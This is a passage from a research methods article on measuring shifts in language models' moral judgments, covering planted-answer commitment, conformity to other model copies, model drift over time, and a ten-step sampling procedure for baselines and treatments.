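
Their second experiment shows that such a reminder can have a strong effect. The researchers told each model that a rating it hadn't preferred was its own previous answer, the user's or another AI's. They counted the model as committed if this planted rating became more probable than the rating that was originally most probable.

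| Model | "Your" previous answer | The user's | Another AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0% | 44.1% | 17.2% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 40.7% | 12.8% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.2% | 12.2% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.2% | 10.7% | 7.9% |

The effect is much weaker in the newer models but persists. A model's baseline verdict is therefore part of the experimental treatment when it is included in a later prompt. The response format can matter too. According to the published prompts, the baseline asked for a single digit, while this experiment asked for a digit followed by a justification. This difference doesn't affect the comparisons between sources, because all three used the same format.

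The commitment rule has the same weakness as a count of flips. If the original and planted ratings start at 0.51 and 0.49, a tiny shift counts as commitment, but if they start at 0.95 and 0.05, the shift must be large. In four of the eight models, commitment was significantly less likely when the model had been more certain at baseline. Some of the difference between models may therefore reflect how certain they were at baseline.

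In the third experiment, three other copies of the model argued for or against its first answer. Wang and Koch counted the model as conforming if the probability of its first answer ended below 0.5. When all three copies opposed that answer, five more capable models conformed in 41.5% of trials and two less capable ones in 91.5%. But the models were also counted as conforming in 14.5% and 25.9% of trials, respectively, when all three copies supported the answer. On a seven-point scale, an answer's probability can end below 0.5 because some of it moved to the next number, or because it was never above 0.5. The full-support trials are a useful baseline for interpreting the others, and the gap between the two groups of models is far too large for this problem to explain.

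### When the model changes during the study

Suppose a researcher collects her baseline in June and gets a particular judgment in 17 of 20 responses. In July the company updates the model, which lowers the probability of that response from 0.85 to 0.70. In August she adds an argument that has no effect and gets the same judgment in 14 of 20 responses. She will wrongly attribute the 15-point drop to the argument, and collecting more samples in either month would make her more confident in that conclusion.

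Huang found that a model can change while its name stays the same, and so treats the date on which a provider ran the model as part of what a study measures. Yorke's results show no sign of such a change between May and August. Yorke ran one judge setup in both months under the same unpinned name, and 19.3% of outcomes differed. The October reruns differed on 21.2%, even though they were all done on one day with a pinned version.

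The remedy is to collect the baseline again alongside the treatment, mixing the two kinds of request in random order so that any change affects both equally. A baseline from an earlier study is useful for choosing scenarios and planning sample sizes, but it shouldn't serve as the comparison. A pinned model version helps where the provider offers one, but Yorke's reruns show that it doesn't make individual verdicts repeatable.

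A long study can also repeat a small set of scenarios every day. The set should include some on which the model's answers are almost evenly split, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability near 0.5 much further than one near 1. If the daily results drift, the researcher can compare each treatment sample only with baseline samples from the same day. If the change is large, she has to treat the periods before and after it as two different models.

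### A procedure

The following steps suit a study of whether an argument, cue or rewording changes a model's moral judgments. The numbers are a reasonable starting point when the model chooses between two verdicts.

1. Fix the verdicts, the balanced question forms, the generation settings and the smallest shift that would matter. Remove faulty scenarios now, for reasons that don't depend on the model's answers.
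2. Draw 20 screening samples per scenario. Record the counts, normalized entropy and leading share, and assign each scenario to a stability band. Keep the unstable ones.
3. Choose the final sample sizes. Twenty per condition is enough for an average over many scenarios. For claims about single scenarios, allow 100 or more where the leading share is below 0.7.
4. Collect three new sets of samples in random order over the same days: a baseline, a second baseline with nothing changed, and the treatment. Use equal numbers in the two baselines and the treatment, and don't reuse the screening samples.
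5. If the treatment prompt includes extra material, such as a reminder of an earlier answer, collect a control set with that material alone.
6. For each scenario, subtract the baseline response probability from the treatment one. Average the shifts with equal weights and bootstrap whole scenarios to get an interval. Report the average size of the shifts as well, since movements in opposite directions cancel.
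7. Calculate the same quantities between the two baselines. The average size of those shifts is the noise floor, and the flips between them are false flips.
8. Report treatment flips beside false flips, and both by stability band. If a scenario has no clear modal judgment, say so instead of assigning it one.
9. Fit the hierarchical model if the study makes claims about particular scenarios, and publish the raw counts with the fitted values.
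10. Compare the earliest and latest baseline samples. If they differ by more than chance allows, analyse the periods separately.
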